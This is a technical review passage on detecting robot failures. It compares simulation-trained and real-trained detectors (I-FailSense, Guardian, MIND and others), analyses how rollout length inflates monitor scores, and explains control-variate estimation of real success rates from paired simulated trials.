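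Fall predictors that use body readings also carry over from simulation to real robots. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained one for the G1 on 65,536 simulated falls. They labelled the first two thirds of each fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and left out the ambiguous steps in between. In their introduction, they report a false-positive rate below 0.1% in real-world experiments, but don't specify whether the rate is per step or per run. If it is per step, a rate of 0.1% at 50 steps a second would mean a false alarm every 20 seconds.

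*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested a fall predictor for Digit, another two-legged robot, while someone pushed the standing robot. The predictor raised no false alarms in simulation. Its false-alarm rate on hardware is unknown because each alarm in the 13 live runs activated a recovery controller, so nobody could tell whether the robot would have fallen without it. RAPT's tests avoid this problem by labelling each run according to whether the experimenters introduced a disturbance.

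A fall shows up clearly in a robot's joints and tilt, but many failures of robot arms do not. An arm that puts the wrong mug on the shelf moves much as it would with the right one, so a monitor needs a camera to tell the mugs apart.

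## I-FailSense and Guardian: image-based detectors trained on simulated failures

I-FailSense and Guardian use camera images and the written instruction to detect failures, such as an arm shelving the wrong mug. They don't need the policy's activations, so they can be moved from a simulated robot to a real one even if the two run different policies. Both detectors were trained partly on simulated failures. When trained only on simulated data, I-FailSense misclassified about 70% of successful real recordings as failures. It worked better when its last training stage used only real examples than when it used both real and simulated ones, while Guardian worked best with both.

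### Failures made by swapping the instruction

*I-FailSense* focuses on attempts where the robot does something sensible that doesn't match its instruction. Its training examples are successful demonstrations, half of them paired with a wrong instruction. For example, a recording of an arm lifting the red block is labelled a success when paired with "lift the red block" and a failure when paired with "lift the blue block".

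The simulated examples come from CALVIN, a benchmark with 34 tasks and about 150 demonstrations of each. Each wrong instruction belongs to the same category as the right one, such as lifting or rotating, so the differences are subtle. The real examples come from DROID, with 6,000 for training and 276 for testing. Their wrong instructions are chosen at random, apparently from the whole collection. Besides having different images, the DROID set should therefore have many mismatches that are more obvious than those in CALVIN.

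The detector works as follows.

1. Place several moments of a recording, from one or two cameras, side by side in a single image, and give it to PaliGemma2, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, together with the instruction.
2. Train the model to answer "success" or "fail". This stage uses LoRA on the language layers and also adjusts the layer that links them to the image encoder.
3. Freeze the model and train three small classifiers that read its activations at three depths.
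4. Take a vote in which each classifier has one vote and the model's own answer has two.

With these weights, the model's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

### Real successes mistaken for failures

On CALVIN's test recordings, I-FailSense was right 91% of the time with one camera and 88% with two. The next table shows its results on the real DROID recordings. All I-FailSense versions went through step 2 in simulation and differ only in the data used for the step 3 classifiers. For comparison, the table includes PaliGemma2 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL, neither of which was trained to detect failures.

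| Classifiers trained on | Cameras | Accuracy | F1 | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PaliGemma2) | 1 | 54% | 0.60 | 38% | 30% |
| None (PaliGemma2) | 2 | 51% | 0.61 | 28% | 25% |
| Simulated | 1 | 56% | 0.40 | 83% | 71% |
| Simulated | 2 | 62% | 0.46 | 92% | 68% |
| Simulated and real | 1 | 66% | 0.61 | 78% | 46% |
| Simulated and real | 2 | 68% | 0.62 | 86% | 49% |
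| Real | 1 | 71% | 0.69 | 79% | 37% |
| Real | 2 | 74% | 0.73 | 79% | 30% |
| None (Qwen2.5-VL) | 1 | 69% | 0.61 | 90% | 52% |
| None (Qwen2.5-VL) | 2 | 75% | 0.71 | 91% | 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, with successes as the positive class. *I-FailSense* defines the classes this way, but its discussion of the DROID results attributes the low recall to unrecognised failures. If recall instead measured the share of failures caught, the simulation-trained detector with one camera would have caught 29% of failures and flagged 17% of successes. The definition is probably more reliable than the discussion, because Qwen2.5-VL's recall on CALVIN was at least 0.90, yet it caught fewer than half of the failures from another simulator. That difference would be odd if both figures measured the share of failures caught.

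On this reading, the share of failures flagged with one camera fell only from 87% to 83% in the move from CALVIN to DROID, but false alarms rose from 6% to 71%. SAFE's probe and the monitors based on unfamiliarity also gave false alarms on successes unlike those they had learned from.

Training on simulated data still raised accuracy over the untrained model, by 2 percentage points with one camera and 11 with two. F1 fell because it treats successes as the positive class here, and the detector recognised few of them. With failures as the positive class, the usual choice for a failure monitor, the one-camera F1 would have risen from about 0.46 to 0.65. The drop in F1 therefore reflects more false alarms, and isn't evidence that the detector missed more failures after simulated training.

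A new threshold could reduce the false alarms, but the detector would probably then miss many failures. If the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal variance, as in the kitchen example, a threshold set for 10% false alarms would catch about 92% of failures on CALVIN with one camera, but only 18% on DROID. With two cameras, the DROID figure would be 36%. Classifiers trained on real data would raise the two DROID figures to 44% and 51%. These estimates are rough, but they are the same whichever class the published recall refers to. They suggest that performance drops mainly because the scores separate successes from failures less well, which recalibration can't fix.

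The false alarms also cast doubt on I-FailSense's best result in an unfamiliar setting. After training on CALVIN, it detected 89% of 400 failures from another simulator, RLBench, compared with 70% for AHA, a detector trained on failures from that simulator. AHA's figure comes from its own paper, because its test set is not public. The 400 recordings included no successes, so a detector that flags nearly anything unfamiliar would also do well on them.

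### Which layers can learn from simulation

Adding simulated examples to the real ones lowered the classifiers' accuracy on DROID by 5 to 6 percentage points. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 276 recordings, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points. Testing both on the same 276 recordings reduces that error somewhat, but only one training run has been published for each version. The real examples also came from the same collection as the test recordings, which favours classifiers trained only on real examples.

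*I-FailSense* nonetheless credits the earlier adaptation in simulation with part of the success on real recordings. A plausible explanation is that the adapted language layers learn to compare an instruction with a movement, which is much the same problem in simulation and reality, while the small classifiers learn what a mismatch looks like in particular scenes. The model adapted in simulation also kept its two votes in every version, so the classifiers trained on real data could overrule it only when they all agreed.

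No version trained the classifiers on real data on top of the unadapted PaliGemma2. The improvement from 54% to 71% with one camera therefore combines the effects of the simulated adaptation and the real classifiers, and either might account for most of it. The paper also gives no accuracy for the individual classifiers, so the depths can't be compared. An engineer could keep the simulated adaptation and retrain the classifiers on real recordings, but should also check whether the adaptation is worth having, since Qwen2.5-VL did about as well without it.

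SAFECAST's activation probe showed the opposite result, with a higher F1 after training on simulated data, but the real-data detector it was compared with had only 76 training rollouts. Simulated data may have added little where 6,000 real examples were already available.

### Guardian's two sources of failures

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a wider range of mistakes. They took successful runs of 52 tasks in RLBench, where a program can replay a task with altered movements, and made one subtask fail in each run. The gripper either stayed open, missed the object, took the wrong object, or left the right one in the wrong place or state.

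Guardian's real recordings came from BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations on a WidowX arm. Nobody can replay a recorded demonstration with a worse grasp, so the researchers created failures by keeping the images and changing the instruction, as I-FailSense does, or by replacing the final image with the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing. For both the simulated and real data, they also made faulty plans, for example by deleting a step or putting steps in the wrong order.

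The training set contains 18,166 simulated examples and 12,710 real ones, so about 59% are simulated. About half of all examples are successes. The real examples include no staged or accidental robot failures, so every example of a gripper closing beside its target comes from simulation.

Guardian is a version of InternVL3, a general vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned using LoRA with the image encoder frozen. It receives images from before and after a subtask, writes a short chain of reasoning and answers whether the subtask succeeded. It also checks a proposed plan against the opening image.

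Pacaud and colleagues tested the effect of each source on three real benchmarks that supplied no training data. RoboFail contains staged failures, UR5-Fail contains subtasks that a policy attempted on a UR5 arm, and RoboVQA includes both human arms and a robot. The figures are accuracies, averaged over plans and executions where a benchmark has both.

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
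|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Simulated and real | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Simulated data alone helped on one benchmark, hurt on another and made almost no difference on the third. Real data alone wasn't much better. Using both raised accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from having more examples. The combined set was the largest, and Pacaud and colleagues did not compare the three sets at equal size. They also found that accuracy kept rising as they added data of both kinds.

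Guardian's simulated and real examples also complement each other, unlike I-FailSense's. The simulated ones include bad grasps, which the real ones lack, and the real ones show ordinary scenes filmed with ordinary cameras. In I-FailSense, CALVIN and DROID supplied the same kind of failure, a mismatched instruction, so simulation added little beyond unrealistic images.

The full Guardian model correctly judged 86% of executions on RoboFail, 77% on UR5-Fail and 85% on RoboVQA. GPT-4o, a general model with no such training, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. On plans, Guardian scored 70% on RoboFail and 89% on UR5-Fail, compared with 67% and 85% for GPT-4o, but the RoboFail results come from only 30 plans.

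In 68 to 93% of Guardian's mistakes on the three benchmarks, the first error in its written reasoning was in the description of the images. More simulated examples may not fix this if the frozen image encoder misses the relevant detail.

### An independent test

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and compared specialised detectors with the general models they were built on. The version of I-FailSense trained on CALVIN had a balanced accuracy of 0.503 and its base model, PaliGemma2, had 0.506, both at chance. I-FailSense flagged 73% of the recordings in a set made up entirely of failures, but its overall score means that it flagged successes about as often as failures.

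Overall, Guardian scored 0.627 and the original InternVL3 scored 0.629. Guardian scored higher on the two sets that Pacaud and colleagues released, with 0.742 against 0.578 on UR5-Fail and 0.850 against 0.560 on the BridgeData V2 failures. On the other eleven sets that contain both outcomes, Guardian averaged 0.596 and InternVL3 averaged 0.639. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that specialised training made the detectors worse outside the data they were tuned on.

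Guardian's drop may also come from the input format. Those two sets are the only ones that show just the start and end of a movement, as Guardian's training data did. The others supply video of a whole attempt. Cutting those videos into subtasks, each with a start and an end image, would show how much of the drop is due to format.

### Trials on a UR5 arm

Pacaud and colleagues also let Guardian supervise a real UR5 arm, which did not appear in its training data. The robot put food in a box, arranged fruit on coloured plates and stacked cups. If Guardian rejected a plan or a subtask, the system replanned or repeated the movement, up to three times. In half the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one while the robot was working.

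| Detector | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3 without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Failure training, no written reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Under disturbance, Guardian's improvement from 9 to 38 successes is much too large to be chance. A good part of it comes from retrying, since even the untrained detector raised the total to 25. In undisturbed trials, the untrained detector reduced successes from 34 to 28, probably because it interrupted attempts that were going well. Guardian raised them from 34 to 44, a gain that is borderline significant for samples of this size.

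The trials show that training a detector on failures is useful on a robot, but not which source of training data made it useful. Finding that out would require repeating the trials with detectors trained on each source separately. The results include only the robot's success rate, so the numbers of false alarms and missed failures are unknown.

### Checks after the movement, with no target error rate

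I-FailSense checks a recording of the finished attempt, while Guardian checks a plan before the robot moves and a subtask after it ends. If the gripper misses a cup, Guardian can prevent the arm from moving to the stack empty, but neither detector can stop the gripper before it hits the table. Detection after the fact would usually score zero on VLA-TuG's measure of early detection.

The images these detectors use show how the movement ended, which makes their task easier, so their accuracies can't be compared with those of step-by-step monitors. Guardian is also much slower than SAFE's probes, taking 4.3 seconds per check, or 0.68 seconds in the version that answers without written reasoning.

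Neither detector uses a threshold chosen to meet a target error rate. Each I-FailSense classifier picks the more likely outcome before the classifiers vote, and Guardian answers yes or no. On executions, Guardian's measured false-alarm rate was 9% and it missed 24% of failures across four test sets, two of them built by the same method as its training data. These rates are for single checks, so if errors were independent, an attempt with five successful subtasks would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm.

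An engineer could calibrate either detector by using a probability instead of the final verdict. For I-FailSense, this could be the average of the classifiers' probabilities, which gives one score per attempt. Guardian could score each subtask by the probability of a "no", and the highest of these would be the score for the attempt. The engineer could then set the simplest conformal threshold using scores from real successes.

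## Why a monitor can score well in simulation and worse on a robot

A monitor can score worse on a robot than in simulation even when it is trained on rollouts from the robot. Ahmed and colleagues built monitors by the same method in both settings and trained each one on rollouts from the setting where they tested it. ROC-AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 with OpenVLA in simulation, but 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how the rollouts ended. Simulated failures ran to the step limit, while an operator stopped the robot soon after something went wrong. A controlled check suggests that the small number of robot rollouts was not the reason.

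### The scores in both settings

The MIND monitor passes a policy's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. On LIBERO-Spatial, about 50 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features are active at a time. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper closing next", if that description is right at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and it keeps the name only if the same holds in new rollouts. The monitor records which named features are active, what fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames each was active for, and how often each switches on and off. A logistic model computes a failure score from this record. MIND learns from the frames after the onset of a failure, unlike VLA-TuG, which learns from the frames leading up to it.

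The table gives ROC-AUC with 95% intervals. The last column is for a monitor that reads the full activations instead of the named features.

| Setting | Policy | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | OpenVLA | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| LIBERO-Object | OpenVLA | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 0.91 (0.81–0.98) |
| LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA | 0.92 (0.83–0.99) | 0.92 (0.84–0.99) |
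| Four LIBERO tasks | π0.5 | 0.991 (0.980–1.000) | 0.988 (0.973–0.999) |
| Simulated pot lifting, opening frames only | LingBot-VLA | 0.58 (0.50–0.65) | 0.60 (0.52–0.67) |
| Simulated bell pressing, opening frames only | LingBot-VLA | 0.72 (0.63–0.81) | 0.63 (0.48–0.77) |
| Real arm, pot and lid on a stove | π0.5 | 0.70 (0.44–0.95) | 0.74 (0.45–0.93) |
| Real arm, stacking cups | π0.5 | 0.60 (0.33–0.86) | 0.61 (0.32–0.85) |

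Both monitors score lower on the real arm than in simulation, so the sparse features do not explain the drop. The intervals for the real trials are very wide because each task had only 8 successes, with 11 failures on the stove task and 14 on the cup task. Other variants of the monitor reached 0.84 on the stove task and 0.70 on the cup task, but these were the best of several, and another variant scored 0.68 and 0.43.

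### Cutting the simulated data to the robot's size

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the monitors scored worse on the robot only because there were too few robot rollouts. They drew random subsets of OpenVLA's simulated rollouts with the same numbers of failures and successes as the robot data (11 and 8, or 14 and 8). They then trained and scored a monitor on each subset as they had on the robot, leaving out one rollout at a time. The median ROC-AUC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. They also retrained the robot monitors on 6, 10 or 14 randomly drawn rollouts, and the scores did not rise with the number of rollouts.

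Small training sets therefore don't explain the gap, at least not on average. This check covers only the last stage of training, because the subsets kept the features and names learned from the full simulated data. Chance is harder to rule out. The interval for the stove task contains 0.86, and a monitor with a true ROC-AUC of 0.86 would score 0.70 or lower on a test of this size a few percent of the time.

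Ahmed and colleagues prefer the explanation that the simulated recordings contain more of each failure. In OpenVLA's failed simulated rollouts, 64 to 66% of the frames came after the failure onset. On the robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after the onset, so only 9 to 14% of the frames came after it. If an attempt goes wrong after 16 seconds, those two seconds make up 11% of the recording. To match the simulated share, the recording would have to continue for about 30 seconds after the onset.

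A longer recording gives the monitor more chances to detect that the lid is on the floor, but lack of time may not be the only problem. In simulation, MIND's median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after the onset. The robot works at 20 steps a second, so two seconds is about 40 steps, enough for a typical alarm if the score rose as quickly on the robot. The short recordings may have done more harm in training, since MIND learns what failure looks like only from frames after the onset. The cut-down simulated sets matched the number of failed rollouts, but each one still contained a long stretch of failure.

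A direct test of the explanation would be to end the simulated failures two seconds after onset, then retrain and rescore the monitor. Ahmed and colleagues do not report this experiment. The closest evidence comes from their work with LingBot-VLA, where they scored only the first six or eight frames so that rollout length could not reveal the outcome. The simulated scores were 0.58 and 0.72, about as low as the robot's. In the pot task, 58 of 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, too late to appear in the scored frames. The policy and tasks differ from those on the robot, so this evidence supports the explanation but does not prove it.

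### A useless monitor with a perfect score

Suppose a probe outputs 0.1 at every step, whatever the robot does, and the failure score is the running total of these outputs, as in SAFE-MLP. Successful rollouts end when the robot finishes the task, between steps 90 and 120. In every failed rollout, the failure begins at step 70.

| How failed rollouts end | Last step | Final score, failures | Final score, successes | ROC-AUC |
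|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time limit | 200 | 20 | 9–12 | 1.00 |
| An operator stops the robot | 80 | 8 | 9–12 | 0.00 |
| All rollouts cut at step 70 | 70 | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a threshold just above 12 catches every failure with no false alarms. But the alarm goes off at step 121, 51 steps after the mistake, and detects only that the robot is taking longer than usual. In the second row, the same probe ranks every success as more suspicious than every failure. The shares of post-onset frames in the two rows, 65% and 12.5%, are close to those in Ahmed and colleagues' simulated and real rollouts, respectively.

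A score that doesn't accumulate has a milder version of the same problem, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If noise alone crosses the threshold at 1% of steps, the alarm goes off in 63% of 100-step rollouts and 87% of 200-step rollouts.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect with a "clock", a monitor that reads only the elapsed time. The test used 816 new simulated episodes of a GR00T policy. Changing only the stopping rule raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500, when every episode lasted equally long, to 0.965, when successful episodes ended as soon as the policy succeeded.

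They also derive the most that any such clock could achieve. An alarm at step τ catches the failures still running at τ and spares the successes that have already ended. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore

½(1 + D),

where D is the largest gap, at any one step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. Anyone can calculate this from rollout lengths and outcomes before building a monitor. Across 25 released sets of rollouts from Sentinel, FIPER and SAFE, the ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran on to the time limit.

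### Which published scores are exposed

A high ceiling means that rollout length could produce a high score, but a given monitor may not have relied on it. Whether length can produce a high score depends on the evaluation. Sentinel's evaluation counts a warning at any step of a failed rollout as a detection, so a late alarm counts as much as an early one. In Sentinel's real-robot chair-pushing data, every failure lasted longer than every success. A clock calibrated by Sentinel's rule caught all ten failures and interrupted two of ten successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the variants of STAC.

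On four of FIPER's five tasks, the clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy. On the task with the T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. FIPER's alarms on that task mostly came early, so they did not simply reflect elapsed time, but the clock scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. On time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for later alarms, the clock was never significantly ahead. When Li, Fan and colleagues compared only rollouts still running a quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER beat chance on two tasks, but not on the T-shaped block.

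In simulation, SAFE cuts rollouts to equal lengths, which removes the effect within each task. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, this lowered the clock's ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.59. The clock still scores above chance because the evaluation pools tasks with different cut-offs and failure rates. Task difficulty alone can produce a high pooled score. A score based only on each task's failure rate in other rollouts reached 0.84, about the same as SAFE's results for this policy on unseen tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because SAFE tested three unseen tasks at a time and trained its probes without outcomes from those tasks.

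In SAFE's released data, part of the apparent drop from simulation to reality comes from rollout length. One simple score, the improbability of the policy's least likely action token, had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 on full simulated rollouts and 0.63 after the extra steps were cut. On two real robots, where rollouts within each task had equal length, this score and seven similar ones reached only 0.42 to 0.55. Cutting the extra steps in simulation therefore accounts for more than half of the drop.

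MIND's LIBERO scores come from whole rollouts, including the long stretch after the failure, so they could partly reflect how long an attempt has run. Ahmed and colleagues show that MIND does more than track elapsed time. They compared it with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. That rule raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, much later than MIND. SAFECAST's scores in simulation may also partly reflect elapsed time.

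### How FailureSpot and ActProbe measure timing

*FailureSpot* evaluates each step separately. Its probe first learns from signs in the planned actions, such as conflicting plans, freezing or very large movements. It then learns from a few rollouts in which a person marked the onset of failure frame by frame. In testing, the steps of a failed rollout count as normal before the onset and as failures from then on. The table gives ROC-AUC on seven unseen LIBERO-10 tasks.

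| | π0, steps | π0, rollouts | π0-FAST, steps | π0-FAST, rollouts | OpenVLA, steps | OpenVLA, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FailureSpot*, MLP | 0.905 | 0.818 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.630 | 0.503 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.766 | 0.677 | 0.819 | 0.695 | 0.647 | 0.545 |

The step-level figure measures how well a probe recognises that the robot is already failing. It doesn't measure early warning, because a high score just before the onset counts as an error. It also rewards scores that simply rise with elapsed time, unless the rollouts have equal lengths. In the example above, with equal numbers of successes and failures, using elapsed time as the score would give a step-level ROC-AUC of about 0.97. A good step-level figure doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. On seen tasks with OpenVLA, FailureSpot's MLP scored 0.745 on steps but only 0.506 on rollouts. This can happen if successful rollouts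 contain brief spikes as high as the scores of real failures.

*FailureSpot* also reports that, at its best threshold, the average alarm comes before the average true onset. But averages can hide late alarms. If two failures both begin at step 50 and their alarms come at steps 10 and 80, the average alarm is five steps early even though the second is 30 steps late. The share of failures with an alarm before their own onset would avoid this problem, and it is easy to calculate from the hand-marked onsets.

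*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no onset labels. Its probe uses two numbers calculated from the planned actions, the disagreement between consecutive plans and the size of the movements, along with the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction. The paper plots F1 against the average time of the first alarm, scaled to the length of the rollout. On unseen tasks in three simulated settings, ROC-AUC was 0.88 to 0.99 over whole rollouts and 0.73 to 0.75 when calculated from the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout.

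The first-quarter figure is more useful, but a quarter of a long rollout has more steps than a quarter of a short one. In the example, the first quarter covers 50 steps of a failure and at most 30 of a success, so the useless probe again has a perfect score. ActProbe's scores are far from perfect, so it did not rely on length to that extent. But if the quarter refers to each rollout's own length, the clock among ActProbe's inputs may account for some of its score. Without onset labels, an alarm 40% of the way through a rollout could also come before or after the decisive mistake.

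Huang and colleagues also ran a test that SAFECAST left out, with both the probe and the threshold taken from simulation. They recorded a humanoid robot attempting two pick-up tasks, 12 times each, and applied the unchanged monitor to the recordings. It gave the right verdict in 6 trials of one task and 5 of the other. SAFE-MLP was right in 2 and 3, and a single-plan version of STAC in 0 and 1. For each task, either an alarm that always goes off or one that never does would have been right in at least 6 of the 12 trials, whatever the outcomes were. The paper doesn't give the number of successful trials, so readers can't tell how many of the monitor's errors were false alarms and how many were missed failures. The result is weak evidence that the monitor transfers, and it doesn't show whether the 15% target for false alarms held.

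### What a held-out test needs

Every comparison should observe failures and successes for the same length of time, for example by comparing only the rollouts still running at a given step. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, in 500 simulated rollouts with 51 failures. Over whole rollouts, counting how often the policy had replanned gave a ROC-AUC of 0.999. Over the first five replans, disagreement between plans made from reworded instructions scored 0.600, and three other signals were at chance. By about the twelfth replan, two of those three had reached 0.70 to 0.79 among the rollouts still running. Checking only at an early point would have missed those two signals, so a test should use several points in time. Results from later points need care, because few rollouts remain and the successes among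 them are the slow ones. In Sentinel's chair data, only two successes were left a quarter of the way to the limit.

To measure advance warning, the test also has to ignore scores after the onset. Cutting only the failed rollouts at that point would bring the length problem back in reverse, as in the operator's row of the table. The test should therefore compare each failure's score up to its onset with the scores of successes at the same task up to the same step. For simulated rollouts, Ahmed and colleagues define the onset as the earlier of the last time the robot dropped the object and the step by which 90% of successes had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. The actual mistake may come well before that 90% step, so an alarm "10 steps after the onset" may come much more than 10 steps after the mistake.

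Simulated and real rollouts should end by the same rule. Where it is safe, the robot can run for a fixed time whatever happens, as the WidowX arm did in SAFE's released rollouts. Otherwise, the simulator can stop each failure after the delay that an operator would need. The rule also affects how much time an alarm can save. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated the benefit of stopping and resetting a simulated robot whose failures all ran to a 220-step limit. Even a monitor that flagged every failure at the first step could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of successes before the unnecessary resets took more time than it saved. If an operator already stops failures after two seconds, an alarm saves less time, so the same calculation gives an even lower tolerable false-alarm rate.

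Finally, researchers should report how many independent tasks a test covers as well as how many rollouts. All 11 of Ahmed and colleagues' stove failures involved the lid, and all 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the cups, so their 25 real failures are closer to two cases than to 25. Scoring each task separately and computing intervals by resampling whole tasks would show this. When Li, Tan and colleagues resampled tasks as well as episodes for one comparison of success rates, the interval widened from [−0.8, 12.0] to [−4.0, 16.0] percentage points. They had ten tasks to resample, but with only two, no interval can show how a monitor would perform on a third.

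## Correcting simulated trials with a few real ones

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of real trials an engineer needs if some real trials show how inaccurate it is. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared simulated and real runs of a small rover that follows a taped track using a camera and a neural network. They added up to ten small patches of noise to the camera images and counted a run as a failure if the rover left the track. They tried 600 such disturbances in simulation, then chose 30 that had made the simulated rover fail and 30 that had not. They tested each of these 60 once on the physical rover and twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons.

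| | Physical rover failed | Physical rover stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated rover failed, the physical one also failed 95% of the time (58 of 61). But the simulated rover failed in only 67.4% of the cases where the physical one did (58 of 86). Each physical run appears twice in the table, so the 28 failures that simulation missed come from at least 14 different disturbances. The number is probably about 16, because 43 disturbances made the physical rover fail and the paper reports 27 that caused failures in both settings.

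The recall of 67.4% also depends on choosing 30 disturbances of each kind. In a typical search, about 70% of the disturbances made the simulated rover fail. With that mix and the same rates of agreement, recall would be about 82%. If only 10% had failed in simulation, recall would be about 18%. A more useful number for an engineer is the share of simulated passes that failed in the physical trial, which was 47% (28 of 59).

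### Why a simulated failure is better evidence than a simulated pass

A tester can replay a simulated failure on the robot, and if the failure is an artefact of the simulator, the only loss is one unnecessary trial. A simulated pass rules out only the causes of failure that the simulator includes. A physical robot faces others, such as a slippery floor, glare or a late motor response, and relying on a false pass can put a dangerous robot into use.

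The near absence of false positives in the rover study is a less general result. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical track was harder, a U shape with tighter turns. That difference alone would produce many missed failures and few false positives. Sohail and colleagues used different tracks to see whether the disturbances worked on more than one layout, so the table doesn't separate the simulator's errors from the effects of changing the track.

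Simulators can be wrong in either direction. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), video-predicting networks used as simulators tended to underestimate how often a policy succeeds. Those in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than the real ones. A monitor's false alarm in simulation is worth investigating, but a thousand simulated successes without a false alarm don't show that the monitor will raise none on the real robot.

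### Matching a simulator to a real scene

The mismatch is smaller when researchers build the simulator around a particular scene. *R2S-Eval* did this for seven tabletop tasks on a two-armed humanoid robot.

1. Copy the robot's shape, joint limits and control interface, and give the simulated cameras the same viewpoints.
2. Make 3D models of the real objects, mostly by scanning them, and place them at their estimated positions.
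3. Replay recorded movements of the real robot, which a person had steered. If a replay fails, shift the object slightly and try again.
4. Train a separate version of each policy on the simulated data and run it in the simulator.

About 98% of the recorded movements eventually worked in simulation. The real and simulated success rates of six policies differed by an average of 2.1 percentage points and at most 7, based on 20 real and 200 simulated trials per task.

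This agreement is closer than random variation should produce. With 20 real trials, a policy's measured success rate is often 10 points off its true rate. Even with a perfect simulator, the real and simulated rates for the three stronger policies should have differed by nearly 9 points on average, but they differed by 2.5. The paper describes the real and simulated runs as independent and doesn't explain the close match. New real trials, run after freezing every simulator setting, would show how much of the agreement remains.

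Step 3 also hides some mismatch, since it accepts an object position that makes the replay work even if the object was somewhere else in the real trial. Differences in friction, sensor noise and compliance (how far parts give way under force) remain, and step 4 is needed because they might have made the policies trained on real data behave erratically in the simulator. Step 4 is a serious obstacle for a monitor that reads a policy's activations, because the simulated policy is a different network from the real one.

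Correcting a simulator with a few real trials depends on the robot and the simulator tending to succeed and fail in the same scenes. If each succeeds in 60% of trials but in unrelated scenes, their success rates match, but a simulated result doesn't help predict the real result in the same scene.

### Estimating the bias from paired trials

Suppose an engineer runs a policy from n randomly chosen starting scenes, both on the robot and in the simulator. F is the real outcome for a scene (1 for success, 0 for failure) and G is the simulated one. The engineer then simulates k more scenes of the same kind. The method of *control variates* estimates the real success rate as

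μ̂ = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k extra scenes,

where β is a number that sets how much the simulator counts. The estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, however wrong the simulator is. The first part has expected value E[F] − βE[G], the second has βE[G], and they add up to E[F]. *Prediction-powered inference*, in its basic form, is the same estimate with β = 1, so it takes the simulated success rate and adds the average gap between real and simulated outcomes.

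Suppose 12 of 20 real trials succeed, 14 of their simulated twins succeed, and the success rate over many more simulated scenes is 75%. With β = 1, the estimate is 75% minus the 10-point gap between the simulated twins and the real trials, or 65%. With β = 0.6, it is 60% + 0.6 × (75% − 70%) = 63%. Both estimates are higher than the 60% measured in the real trials because the simulator did better on the extra scenes than on the 20 paired ones, which suggests that the 20 were slightly harder than average.

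The gain in precision follows from the variance:

Var(μ̂) = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] / n + β² Var(G) / k.

With unlimited simulated trials, the last term disappears. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = Cov(F, G) / Var(G), and inserting this leaves

Var(μ̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(F) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. An average of m real trials alone has variance Var(F)/m. The paired estimate is therefore as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) real trials. For 20 real trials and a correlation of 0.6, that is 20/0.64, or about 31.

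*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves the version for a limited number of simulations, in which ρ² is multiplied by k/(k + n). With 200 extra simulated trials, the 20 real ones are worth about 30, and simulating more adds little. With β = 1 and equal variances, the 20 real trials are worth 25 at best, and if the correlation is below 0.5, using the simulator makes the estimate worse than ignoring it.

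The correlation is uncertain in a sample this small. A measured correlation of 0.6 from 20 pairs is compatible with values from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the 20 trials could be as informative as 21 trials or as 62. High correlations reported for simulators also often compare averages rather than single trials. The simulator in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* reached 0.87 after fine-tuning, but this compares success rates averaged over 20 trials per task. Such averages can correlate because some tasks are harder than others, even when the results of single trials don't correlate at all, so 0.87 shouldn't be used in the formula.

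### What the method saved in robot trials

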